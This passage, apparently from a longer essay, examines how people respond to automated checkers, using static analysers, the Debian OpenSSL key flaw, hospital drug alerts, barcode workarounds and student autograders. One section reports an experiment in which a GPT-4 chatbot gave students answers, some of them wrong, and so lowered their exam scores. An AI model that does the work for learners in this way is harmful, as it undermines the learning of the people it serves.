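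The engineers' explanation was that the nightly list forced people to put aside their current work and recall code they might not have written. In the triage rule, warning people during review lowers c, the effort of investigating. But the nightly list also covered existing code, while the later warnings covered new changes. Google's developers judged 74% of problems found during compilation to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes this difference to a survivor effect, because testing and review have usually caught the worst faults before code is in use. The improvement at Facebook therefore probably came from both easier investigation and more worthwhile warnings.

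A higher repair rate doesn't necessarily mean better understanding either. During review, Facebook counts a warning as acted on if the developer updates the change and the warning disappears, which a cosmetic edit would also achieve. At Google, developers clicked to apply suggested fixes about 3,000 times a day. Many were no doubt correct, but applying a correct fix from the tool is little evidence that the developer could have found it.

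Companies also limit how many false warnings an analyser may produce. Coverity aimed for a rate below 20% in its established checks, and found that people started ignoring the tool when the rate passed 30%. In Christakis and Bird's survey, 90% of developers would accept a rate of 5%, but only 24% would accept 20%. Google's limit for checks during code review is 10%, and it counts a warning as false if the developer took no useful action after seeing it, even if the fault was real and the developer failed to understand it.

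This definition gives people who write checks a reason to make their messages clearer, as they did for the formatting function. It may also lead them to drop checks for real faults that are hard to explain. Coverity gave up looking for concurrency errors for many years. These errors arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, and they were not too difficult to find but were too difficult to explain to many users. Over time, developers and checkers may therefore shape each other, leaving developers with warnings that are easy to act on and fewer that require real diagnosis. Neither company's account measures how far this has gone.

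Incentives were enough, without surrogation, to make some customers want fewer warnings. Bessey and colleagues describe a company that had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors Coverity had found. When it upgraded to a better version of the tool, the total jumped to 3,600, and the manager was furious. Managers earned bonuses when the number of errors fell, so some companies never upgraded. Others refused to upgrade before a release, when finding new errors would have helped most. The people who ran the tool were often judged only on whether every program in the nightly build finished successfully.

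### The Debian OpenSSL flaw

In May 2008, the developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, announced that they had accidentally broken the way it generated secret keys while trying to silence warnings. The warnings came from Valgrind, which is not a static analyser because it checks a program's memory use while the program runs, but the maintainer faced much the same choices as a developer responding to a static analyser.

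The fault was in Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. OpenSSL collects unpredictable data in a pool and uses it to produce random numbers. Its developers sometimes added to this pool blocks of memory that the program had not completely filled, reasoning that the leftover contents could do no harm and might add a little randomness. Valgrind warns about the use of unfilled memory, so people debugging programs that used OpenSSL got many warnings. Debian's *Bug#363516* (2006) records an April 2006 request to clean up the random number generator so that Valgrind would stop producing these warnings.

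*Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) explains that the warnings pointed to two lines of code that looked the same. Both mixed a block of memory into the pool. One was unnecessary, and OpenSSL already had a setting to switch it off. The other was in the function that added the real unpredictable data. An early bug report had included a correct fix elsewhere in the code. Debian's maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, tried to find the cause but misdiagnosed it. He argued that because several parts of the program caused the same warning, the fault must lie in the function they shared.

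On 1 May 2006, Roeckx wrote to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list, showed them the two lines and suggested removing both. He admitted that he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (random number generator). The only effect he could see was that the pool might receive less randomness, and he asked what others thought. An OpenSSL developer replied that unfilled memory contributed "not much" and that he favoured removing the lines if it helped with debugging. Someone else agreed but mentioned that the existing setting had already removed the warnings for them. Debian marked the bug as fixed two weeks later.

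The developer was right that OpenSSL's security did not depend on unfilled memory, as Kettlewell (2008), who had filed the original request, wrote after the flaw became public. But one of the deleted lines had also added all the useful randomness. Without it, almost nothing varied except the number that the operating system assigns to each running program. For each type and size of key, Debian could now produce only 32,767 different keys for SSH, a system for logging in to other computers. An attacker could generate them all in advance.

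Valgrind no longer issued warnings, and the numbers would also have passed conventional tests of randomness. Each sequence looked random by itself, but other computers could produce the same one. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught this, and the flaw went undiscovered for almost two years. According to a reader's comment on his article, the person who discovered it had needed a lot of prime numbers and noticed that too many were the same.

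Cox calls this "a failure of process, not of intelligence", and the messages support that view. Roeckx knew he didn't understand the code and asked the people most likely to understand it. But he didn't name the functions that contained the two lines, and Cox suspects the developers answered without looking them up. He thinks a proper review of the change would probably have caught the mistake. Another reader objected that agreeing to remove code for debugging is different from agreeing to remove it from the version everyone uses, and Cox accepted that the reply might have approved removing it only for debugging.

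Roeckx's wish to silence Valgrind was reasonable too, because real memory errors are hard to find among thousands of irrelevant warnings. Debian kept part of the change after fixing the flaw, and Roeckx (2013) wrote in *Valgrind patch leftovers* that there was "nothing wrong" with what remained. The case shows that a sensible response to a noisy checker can be disastrous if the overseer is wrong about what the code does. It is famous because it went so badly, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen.

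### What a repository can't show

Debian's source code alone would show only that someone deleted a line and the warnings stopped. The mailing list records what Roeckx had understood, what he hadn't, and whom he asked. Most suppressions have no such record, and Hu and colleagues found that many changes to them came with no explanation. A developer who traced a warning through the code and established that it was false leaves the same comment as one who copied the suppression from a neighbouring file. Both may be right about the warning, so a correct suppression doesn't show that the developer checked it. The same is true of the correct dismissals by doctors in the Korean emergency department, where most of the dismissed alerts were invalid.

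The code also doesn't record the warnings that developers fixed before they saved their changes. Developers on a project with 200 suppressions might have fixed 20 other warnings or 20,000, and they would look equally dismissive in either case. These studies don't follow individual developers either, so a rise in suppressions could come from the same people becoming less careful, from new contributors, or from new rules in the analyser.

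Letting developers record their judgement of a warning, instead of just dismissing it, would be a small and helpful change to the tools. One developer whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed wanted to do this, for example by noting that a warning was harmless now but would matter under certain conditions. Such a note is a prediction about when the failure will occur, and other people could later check it.

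## Clinical alerts: how clinicians respond to automated warnings

Hospital prescribing software often records explanations that code repositories lack, because a doctor who overrides an alert usually has to give a reason. Researchers can compare that reason with the patient's record and with what the doctor did next. A doctor may correctly dismiss an alert but leave a useless explanation, or may give a good explanation and never act on it.

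### From prescription to override

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, describe how medication alerts work at two hospitals in Riyadh. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record, including current and past medicines. The rules for this comparison came partly from the software's supplier and partly from the hospitals' pharmacists. If a rule matches, an alert appears, and the doctor can cancel the order, change it or override the alert. To override it, the doctor picks a reason from a menu and can then type an explanation.

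All the alerts in Riyadh were soft stops, which let the doctor go ahead after responding. A hard stop blocks the order, either completely or until someone else, such as a pharmacist, approves it. Some systems use both. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. Doctors there who ordered a life-threatening combination of drugs had to stop one of them before continuing. For combinations likely to cause serious injury, they could override the alert by choosing a reason. Less serious warnings appeared on the screen without interrupting.

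An alert can follow its rule exactly and still be useless. To give nine milligrams of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, a doctor may have to order tablets of several strengths. The software may then warn more than once that the patient is getting the same drug twice. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80% of all alerts in Riyadh, and doctors treating inpatients received, on average, more than three alerts for every drug they ordered.

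### How much an alert is worth

Suppose doctors enter 1,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous, and the software flags 9 of the dangerous orders and 190 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 190 | 199 |
| No alert | 1 | 800 | 801 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 199 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of 4.5%. The value is low even though the software catches 90% of the dangerous orders and leaves 81% of the harmless ones alone, because there are 99 harmless orders for every dangerous one. It depends on the patients as well as the software. On a ward where 50 orders in 1,000 were dangerous, the same software would produce 45 true alerts and about 182 false ones, so about 20% of the alerts would be right.

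Under the triage rule, a doctor should investigate an alert when qL > c, where q is the share of alerts that are true, L is the harm from missing a true alert, and c is the effort of investigating one. Here q is 9/199, so L must be more than about 22 times c. If an investigation takes two minutes, missing a true alert must be worse than losing about 44 minutes of a doctor's time. Missing a serious bleed is far worse than that, so the rule seems to require doctors to investigate every alert about one, even though more than 95% are false.

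But investigating a true alert doesn't always prevent harm. The doctor may have already decided to accept the risk, or may already be watching for it. If d is the chance that investigating a true alert prevents harm, the condition becomes qdL > c. If d is one in five, L must be more than about 110 times c. Investigating all 199 alerts would also take over six and a half hours, and c should include whatever other patients lose in that time.

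Doctors can also sort alerts before investigating them. Suppose they can dismiss 150 of the 190 false alerts, such as those about tablet strengths, by glancing at each alert for five seconds, without dismissing any true ones. Of the 49 left, 9 (18%) are true, and investigating them is worthwhile if L is more than about five times c, assuming d is one again. The total time falls from 398 minutes to about 115. This only works if doctors can tell true and false alerts apart at a glance.

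After investigating, this careful doctor overrides all 190 false alerts, or 95.5% of the total. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread overrides 100%. Doctors in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. In this example, that rate would be close to perfect if the overridden alerts were the false ones.

### How often the overrides were right

Reviewers have to read patients' records to find out whether doctors overrode the right alerts. In an American hospital study that Alsaidan and colleagues cite, doctors overrode about 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. Few kinds of alert were close to that average. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in the same study, 98% of overrides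 were appropriate for duplicate drugs, 96.5% for allergies and 62% for interactions. Other alerts, such as those about patients' age and kidney function, must have lowered the average.

In Riyadh, two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79% appropriate. Their sample contained about as many allergy alerts as duplicate alerts, although doctors had overridden roughly 300 times as many duplicate alerts. Weighting each type of alert by its number of overrides raises the figure to about 87%, which would still leave more than half a million inappropriate overrides. The weighted estimate is rough because it depends heavily on only 37 duplicate alerts. The study didn't measure how many patients were harmed.

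The doctors in Riyadh overrode about 98% of dose alerts but only 49% of alerts about new drug allergies, which suggests they had not simply stopped reading them. Yet the reviewers judged only 16 of 37 overrides of new-allergy alerts appropriate, the lowest rate for any kind of alert. The doctors may have recognised that these alerts deserved more attention and still judged many of them badly.

Even when doctors override most alerts, a system can still prevent errors if they respond to a few of the right ones. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* cites research associating drug alerts with a 22% decrease in prescription errors. But Alsaidan and colleagues mention another Saudi study that found no significant difference in errors between periods when one type of alert was on and periods when it was off.

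Across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and between 29% and 100% of the overrides were appropriate. For drug interaction alerts, between 0% and 95% of overrides were appropriate. The 0% comes from only 15 overrides in intensive care, and doctors had justified all of them by saying that the warning was inaccurate.

### Empty reasons and unkept promises

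The reasons doctors in Riyadh gave for overriding alerts contain very little information. For 37.7% of overrides, they selected no reason. For another 43.4%, they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. They typed an explanation for only 0.3%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh". These meaningless entries were rare, at about one override in 460.

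A doctor can type nonsense after making a good decision. The doctor who ordered warfarin tablets of different strengths knows why the order contains the drug more than once. Typing an explanation would take perhaps ten seconds and wouldn't change the prescription. It might help a pharmacist or whoever maintains the alert rules, but only if one of them reads it. The form accepts any text, so the doctor can enter a single letter. The reviewers in Riyadh judged overrides by the patient's clinical situation, so an override could count as appropriate whatever the doctor had typed. But the letter doesn't show whether the doctor read the alert, since someone who hadn't read it could type the same thing.

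More specific override reasons are not always more reliable. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined 26,501 overrides in the intensive care units of an American hospital. Doctors gave "Inaccurate warning" as the reason for 268 of them, or 1%. Reviewers checked 93 of these and judged 61 appropriate, including 40 of the 48 that concerned allergies. They judged all 15 drug-interaction overrides inappropriate, but they counted any interaction that put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. A doctor who was closely monitoring the patient's heart might have chosen "Inaccurate warning" for an alert that was accurate but reasonably seemed irrelevant.

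The allergy alerts also show that people can recognise a fault in a checker without fixing it. Some patients had tolerated the drug before, and in a few cases the software had matched the wrong ingredient. One patient's heparin allergy triggered an alert for salt water because the record also listed the salt water mixed with the heparin. Yet doctors corrected only one of the 48 allergy records during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the next doctor to order the same drug could get the same false alert. The hospital's previous system had let doctors delete a mistaken allergy while overriding the alert, and earlier research had found that doctors cancelled as many as 17% of the allergies that triggered alerts.

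Some of the reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are promises, and researchers can check whether the doctors kept them. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons in Poly and colleagues' review. In Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts, and "will monitor" was their most common reason, making up 33% of the total.

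Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts and judged 338 appropriate. For 121 of these, the doctor had chosen "will monitor as recommended". The reviewers looked for the right test within a set period, such as three weeks for a clotting test on a patient taking warfarin, or three days for a patient taking methotrexate, which can damage the bone marrow. They found it in 43 cases (35.5%). Doctors who had promised to adjust the dose did so, or monitored the patient as required, in 21 of 35 cases.

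An override that was reasonable when the doctor made it may therefore have become unsafe because nobody did the test. Choosing "will monitor" removed the alert immediately, but the test wasn't due until days or weeks later, when no alert was on the screen. Some doctors may have intended to order it and forgotten, and others may have chosen that reason only to get past the alert, but the records don't show which. The 35.5% is probably not typical of all doctors, because Slight and colleagues sampled from the 62 who overrode alerts most often.

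### Does the response fade over time?

More experienced clinicians don't consistently respond better or worse to alerts. In Slight and colleagues' sample, staff physicians, who had more experience, carried out the promised or required action after about 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with about 75% for other prescribers. But in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, junior doctors overrode 64% of their alerts and senior faculty 56%. Both studies compared different people, who may have had different patients and duties, so neither shows how a doctor's responses change with experience.

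The emergency department records fit one prediction of triage, that people look more closely when the stakes are higher. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. But the alerts for the sickest patients may also have been right more often, so doctors could have been responding to better alerts rather than to the stakes.

Ancker and colleagues, whose records fitted an overload explanation better than a habituation one, also found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were a further 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no detectable difference, but this is only weak evidence that workload doesn't matter, because a yearly total doesn't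 capture the effect of an unusually busy afternoon.

Almost a third of the drug alerts a clinician received had already appeared for the same patient within the year. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of the repeats if they had overridden the first alert, and 58.4% if they had accepted it. Overriding repeats may be sensible, because a doctor who has already considered a combination of drugs learns little from a repeated warning. It becomes risky if the patient's condition has changed since the first alert, for instance because their kidneys are failing.

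Ancker and colleagues' test of habituation is less convincing than their test of overload. The response to one of the six new reminders peaked early and then fell, but that reminder was about flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season may already have been vaccinated elsewhere. The response to two others rose slowly and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they could have become habituated to reminders in general before any of the new ones appeared. Their response to a new one would then start low and have little room to fall. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts asking them to recruit patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

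Researchers rarely define alert fatigue in a way that can be measured. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that did, using the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Most reported the number of alerts or how often clinicians accepted or overrode them, as if this were enough to diagnose fatigue.

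Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across kinds of alert. If clinicians ignore alerts because of fatigue, they should override every kind at a similar rate, including the important ones. If they misjudge mainly one kind, that alert may be badly designed or they may underestimate the danger. In Riyadh, override rates ranged from 2% to 98% across kinds of alert, which suggests that fatigue isn't the whole explanation. But the kinds that doctors overrode at least 94% of the time made up nearly 99% of all alerts, so fatigue could still explain most of the overrides.

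Ray and colleagues propose that future studies define alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This would be better than counting overrides, because a doctor who correctly dismisses more false alerts would not count as more fatigued. But it would not identify the cause, since appropriate responses could also fall because doctors had lost skill or the hospital had added harder alerts.

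Even the count of overrides can be wrong. Park and colleagues followed up 182 alerts that the computer log of the Korean emergency department recorded as not overridden. In at least 155 cases, the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours, and the researchers reclassified these as overrides. This group would include any case where a doctor reconsidered the order and then gave the drug for a good reason. Still, the log made it look as though doctors had accepted the alerts, when most of the patients got the drug anyway.

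### Hard stops

Hard stops prevent doctors from dismissing a true alert with one click, but they make false alerts much more harmful. A false alert takes a few seconds or minutes to dismiss with a soft stop, but with a hard stop it can delay treatment that the patient needs. In the example of 1,000 orders, suppose a hard stop blocks all 199 flagged orders, 190 of them wrongly, and each wrongly blocked order does harm D. Blocking them does more good than having no alert only if 9L is greater than 190D, so L must be more than 21 times D. If half the alerts were right, L would only have to be greater than D.

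*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of an almost complete hard stop, with nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert blocked orders for warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. A doctor could override it by phoning the pharmacist, or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing one particular kind of pneumonia. The control group had the usual system, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them about the combination.

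The alert changed what clinicians ordered. After 57% of the alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the equivalent orders in the control group. But in the alert group, one patient waited three days for the antibiotic, another, who was critically ill, never got a preventive course of it, and two others went without warfarin for one and three days. The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early, though at the start it had questioned whether denying the alert to the control group was ethical.

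Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients suffered harm as a result. But orders for only 52 patients had triggered the alert, so about one in 13 of them had a treatment problem. The trial could not establish whether the alert did more good than harm, which would also have required counting how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. Its main measure was whether the doctor reordered the drug, which doesn't show whether the order was dangerous or necessary.

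The alert also became less effective after the first three months, although the groups still differed at the end. This looks like habituation, but the 55 clinicians who triggered the alert saw it only three or four times each on average. Doctors may instead have learned from each other how to get past it.

Most other research on hard stops is more favourable. Bresnick's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a review by Yale researchers of 32 articles. Most of the projects reviewed improved care, and hard stops worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. No study compared how often patients came to harm under each.

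The review also found clinicians satisfying the checker in ways that soft stops make unnecessary. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, but they didn't record it more often, and some avoided the form altogether. In another study, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the alert's threshold. In a third, many staff took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this left contradictory information in the patient's record.

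False data can be worse than a meaningless reason for an override. The letter "S" in an explanation box is unlikely to affect what anyone prescribes, but another doctor may rely on a false pain score, and other software may use it to decide whether to issue an alert.

### Barcodes scanned away from the patient

Many hospitals use barcodes to check that nurses give the right drug to the right patient. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the software compares them with the prescription. The check appears to work well when nurses use it as intended. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* (2021) found that potentially harmful errors fell from 3.0% to 0.3% after a hospital introduced scanning together with automated packaging of single doses. All the remaining potentially harmful errors involved medicine that nurses had not scanned. The study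 had no control group and can't separate the effect of scanning from that of the packaging.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals and identified 15 ways staff bypassed the barcode check. Some nurses copied patients' wristband barcodes and attached the copies to carts, doorframes or the scanner, or wore several on their sleeves. They could then scan a copy without going to the patient. If a nurse scanned a barcode that matched the prescription but gave the medicine to someone else, the software would still record a successful check.

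Other workarounds also produced a correct scan without checking the intended item. A nurse who needed two tablets might scan one packet twice, assuming that the second packet contained the same drug at the same strength. Some nurses relied on the scanner to catch mistakes and no longer read the label or the wristband, which is automation bias. Koppel and colleagues listed this false sense of security as one of 31 probable causes of the workarounds.

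Many of the other causes were practical. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries ran out, and some computer carts were too big for the room. A nurse might also scan a copy of the wristband to avoid waking a patient. These nurses were often trying to give medicine on time with equipment that didn't work properly, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they had stopped caring whether they had the right patient. The researchers did not measure how common each workaround was or how many errors it caused.

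The hospitals did log overrides. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded giving. They attributed more than three-quarters of these overrides to scanning failures without saying what had gone wrong, which is nearly as uninformative as "physician approved override". The log also missed nurses who scanned a copied wristband, because the scan succeeded and they needed no override. A manager who tried to reduce overrides without fixing the wristbands and scanners could therefore encourage more nurses to use copies.

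## Learners who depend on automatic feedback

Feedback dependence means performing well while automatic feedback is available and worse once it is gone. Education offers the clearest test of it, because students who have practised with software that marks every attempt often sit an exam without that software. Hospitals and software companies rarely switch off a checker to find out how well people manage without it.

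The test needs a comparison group as well as an exam. For example, a student might score 90% on exercises with an autograder and 60% on an equally hard exam without one. Practising with the autograder probably did harm only if similar students who never had one score higher on the exam, say 70%. Most studies of automatic feedback lack either the exam or the comparison group.

### Practice with an AI tutor, then an exam

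*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and they then took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the three conditions to which the researchers randomly assigned classes. Some students practised with only their books and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat program built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and instructed to help with the problem and do as the student asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solution and a list, supplied by teachers, of common mistakes. It was told to give hints but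 never the full solution.

The scores below are out of 100, and add each program's estimated effect to the average for students without AI.

| | Practice, with any help allowed | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was modest, at 5.4 points or about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it came from only a short period of practice. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both programs were very successful.

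The students with GPT Base seem to have copied its answers. Their most common message to it was a request for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. If students had studied and believed its faulty reasoning, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Its arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students of this age should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily.

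Practice scores counted towards students' final grades, so copying was rewarded, as getting passes is for the reviewer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The students may not have realised that copying harmed their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

The experiment also followed the same students over four sessions, which is rare in this field. With GPT Tutor, which refused to give answers, the share of conversations in which students never just asked for the answer or repeated the question grew over time. With GPT Base, that share stayed small throughout. Repeated use of a tool therefore didn't in itself lead students to ask for answers more.

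GPT Tutor may have done less harm partly because it had the correct solutions, and not only because it withheld answers. The exam came straight after practice, so the effect might have faded or grown over the following weeks. Current models would get few of these problems wrong, which would raise practice scores but wouldn't help students learn more from copying. FutureEd's *From the Field* cites the Turkish experiment and a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that produces learning.

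People can also learn from AI help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help with algebra and statistics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, although the two hint groups did not differ significantly.

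### Gaming the system

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, use "gaming the system" to mean misusing tutoring software's feedback or help to get correct answers without thinking about the material. A pupil might keep asking for hints until the software gives the answer, or enter 1, 2, 3 and so on until it accepts a number. On a question with four options, trying each in turn takes two and a half attempts on average and requires no knowledge of the subject.

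Baker and colleagues studied 70 pupils, aged about 12 to 14, who were using a tutoring program to learn to draw scatterplots. Observers watched each pupil for 20 seconds at a time, in an order fixed before the lesson, while appearing to look at someone else. They counted behaviour as gaming only if the pupil made several rapid wrong answers or requests for help within the 20 seconds. They made 563 observations, about eight per pupil. Pupils also drew a scatterplot as a test before and after using the program.

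Gaming took up only 3% of the observed time, and the observers saw 24% of the pupils do it. But the more a pupil gamed, the lower their score on the second test tended to be (r = −0.38), and this remained true after allowing for their first test score and general achievement. Off-task chatting took up 11% of the time, but its weaker link with scores could have been due to chance. Since chatting wasted more time than gaming, lost time can't be the main explanation for the lower scores of pupils who gamed.

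The eight pupils who gamed most scored 44% on the second test, compared with 78% for pupils whom the observers never saw gaming. The heavy gamers had also scored much lower on the first test, 8% against 49%. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with 24 pupils who had started equally low but never gamed, and who scored 68% on the second test. That gap is still large, but with so few pupils it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The grouping is also rough, because a pupil observed eight times counted as a heavy gamer if seen gaming just once.

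It is also unclear whether gaming prevented learning. Pupils may have gamed on the steps they found hardest, or they may have cared more about finishing than learning, even when they weren't gaming. Either way, software that blocked gaming might not improve their results. Baker and colleagues thought boredom was an unlikely cause of gaming, because heavy gamers spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour as everyone else. Later evidence makes this less certain, as Baker notes in *Closing the Loop* that pupils game more in lessons whose problems lack the extra text usually included to make them interesting.

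*Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports estimates that 10% to 40% of students game the system at least some of the time, across the learning environments that researchers had studied. The temptation is common, but most students don't seem to act on it even when the software makes it easy.

### Making another attempt more expensive

Students can make small changes to a program and resubmit it until the score goes up, even though a thousand-line program is much harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, thought their third-year software engineering students were "learning the grader, not learning the concepts". They introduced a penalty whenever a team's score fell from one submission to the next. The team permanently lost half the difference, so a fall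 from 89% to 87% limited its final grade to at most 99%.

They compared a term without penalties with the following term, using the same assignment:

| | Without penalties (163 pairs) | With penalties (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per team | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Submissions that lowered the score | 8.5% | 2% |
| Teams whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
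| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

The penalty makes it riskier to use the autograder to find out whether a change is right. Suppose a team has a score of 95%, and its next change will either gain the last 5 points or break something and lower the score by 10, which carries a 5-point penalty. Submitting is worthwhile only if the team is more than 50% sure that the change works. The team can become more certain by running its own tests, and 83 of the 241 students who answered a survey said they had tested more because of the penalties.

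The grades are harder to interpret. The typical team lost almost nothing, but the ten-point drop in the mean suggests that some teams did much worse. The penalties averaged only 1.45 points, so they can't account for most of the drop. One otherwise strong team waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline. Twelve others stopped at 90% or 95% to avoid a penalty. They weren't at risk of one yet, because the rules forgave each team's worst fall and none of these teams had had one.

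Baniassad and colleagues conjecture that grades in the earlier term were inflated because students could submit without risk, and that grades in the later term better reflected students' understanding. An exam without the autograder could have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

Other rules also changed. In the earlier term, students could ask for a grade only once every 12 hours and earned marks for test coverage, the share of their code that their own tests ran. The later term had neither rule, and students received some simple tests to check that their program would run. Without marks for coverage, many students didn't hand in their own tests, so the researchers couldn't check whether those tests had improved.

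Submissions were also counted slightly differently in the two terms. The earlier term's count included every upload students made to share code with their partner, even if they hadn't asked for a grade. Some of that code was probably unfinished, which would raise the number of both submissions and falls. The students almost certainly became more cautious, but the table may exaggerate how much.

### Giving students less detail

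Teachers can also make feedback less specific without penalizing submissions. Zamprogno, Holmes and Baniassad (2020), in *Nudging Student Learning Strategies Using Formative Feedback in Automatically Graded Assessments*, tried this in the same software engineering course. Their autograder had listed every failed test, and students often tried to fix these one at a time and lost sight of what the program was meant to do. The new version showed only how many tests passed for each of 14 features.

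Grades hardly changed from the previous term, with the median one point higher and the mean one point lower. Students stopped asking on the class forum for hints about particular tests. When the teachers asked students what they did after a bad result, 146 of the 237 who gave a useful answer said they looked at their own tests, and 58 said they reread the specification. There was no equivalent survey from before the change, so the claim that students now did this more often rests on the teachers' impressions.

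These better habits may have lasted only while detailed feedback was withheld. In a second-year course, the same researchers stopped returning failed quizzes and told students only which topics to revise. Students then came to office hours with questions about concepts. But when they got their midterm exams back with a mark for each question, they started arguing about individual marks again. This is only the teachers' observation, but it suggests that the students were responding to the feedback they got and had not changed how they studied.

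Too little detail can leave students stuck. In *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019) divided 46 students in an early programming course among three lab sessions. One group learned only which tests had failed, another also saw the expected and actual output, and the third received hints as well. Over three assignments, the groups averaged about 71%, 88% and 94%, respectively. The difference between the two higher-scoring groups was not significant.

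The group that saw only passes and failures submitted most often, especially in the last three days before a deadline. Hao and colleagues think these students probably kept submitting because they had no other way to tell whether they were on the right track, although a teacher looking at the submission log might have accused them of gaming the autograder. Similarly, a reviewer who reruns a failing test many times may be trying to diagnose the failure with a checker that doesn't explain it.

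The third-year students may have coped better with less detail because they had to write their own tests and knew more about programming. They also couldn't guess rapidly, because they could request a grade only twice a day, while the beginners had unlimited attempts. But Hao and colleagues' study had only three lab sessions, so some of the difference between its groups may have come from the sessions themselves.

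### Evidence that automatic feedback helps

The study most favourable to autograders also shows how hard it is to tell whether students are learning or only satisfying the checker. Zhang, Burte and colleagues (2025) followed 199 students in a Python course at five American community colleges in *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts*. Each submission had its own feedback page, so the researchers could see whether students opened it. After an imperfect submission, students who had opened the page scored higher on their next attempt 38.5% of the time, compared with 33.8% for those who had not.

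Students who opened more feedback pages got higher project scores, although time spent on a project predicted scores slightly better. The researchers didn't randomly assign students to read feedback, so the more conscientious students may simply have read more of it. The same autograder produced both the feedback and the scores, so a student who understood the mistake and one who merely found out what the autograder would accept would both count as having improved. Zhang and colleagues show that feedback helps students get better scores while they have it, which is also true of GPT Base.

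Evidence about what students can do on their own is more relevant to dependence, and some of it is reassuring. Programming students have learned to test their own work while using immediate feedback from an autograder, and students from under-represented groups, including women, seem to gain confidence from that feedback. Zamprogno and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Clariana and Koul, which found that letting students retry a question worked better than other feedback when the questions required higher-order reasoning, but worse when they came word for word from the teaching material.

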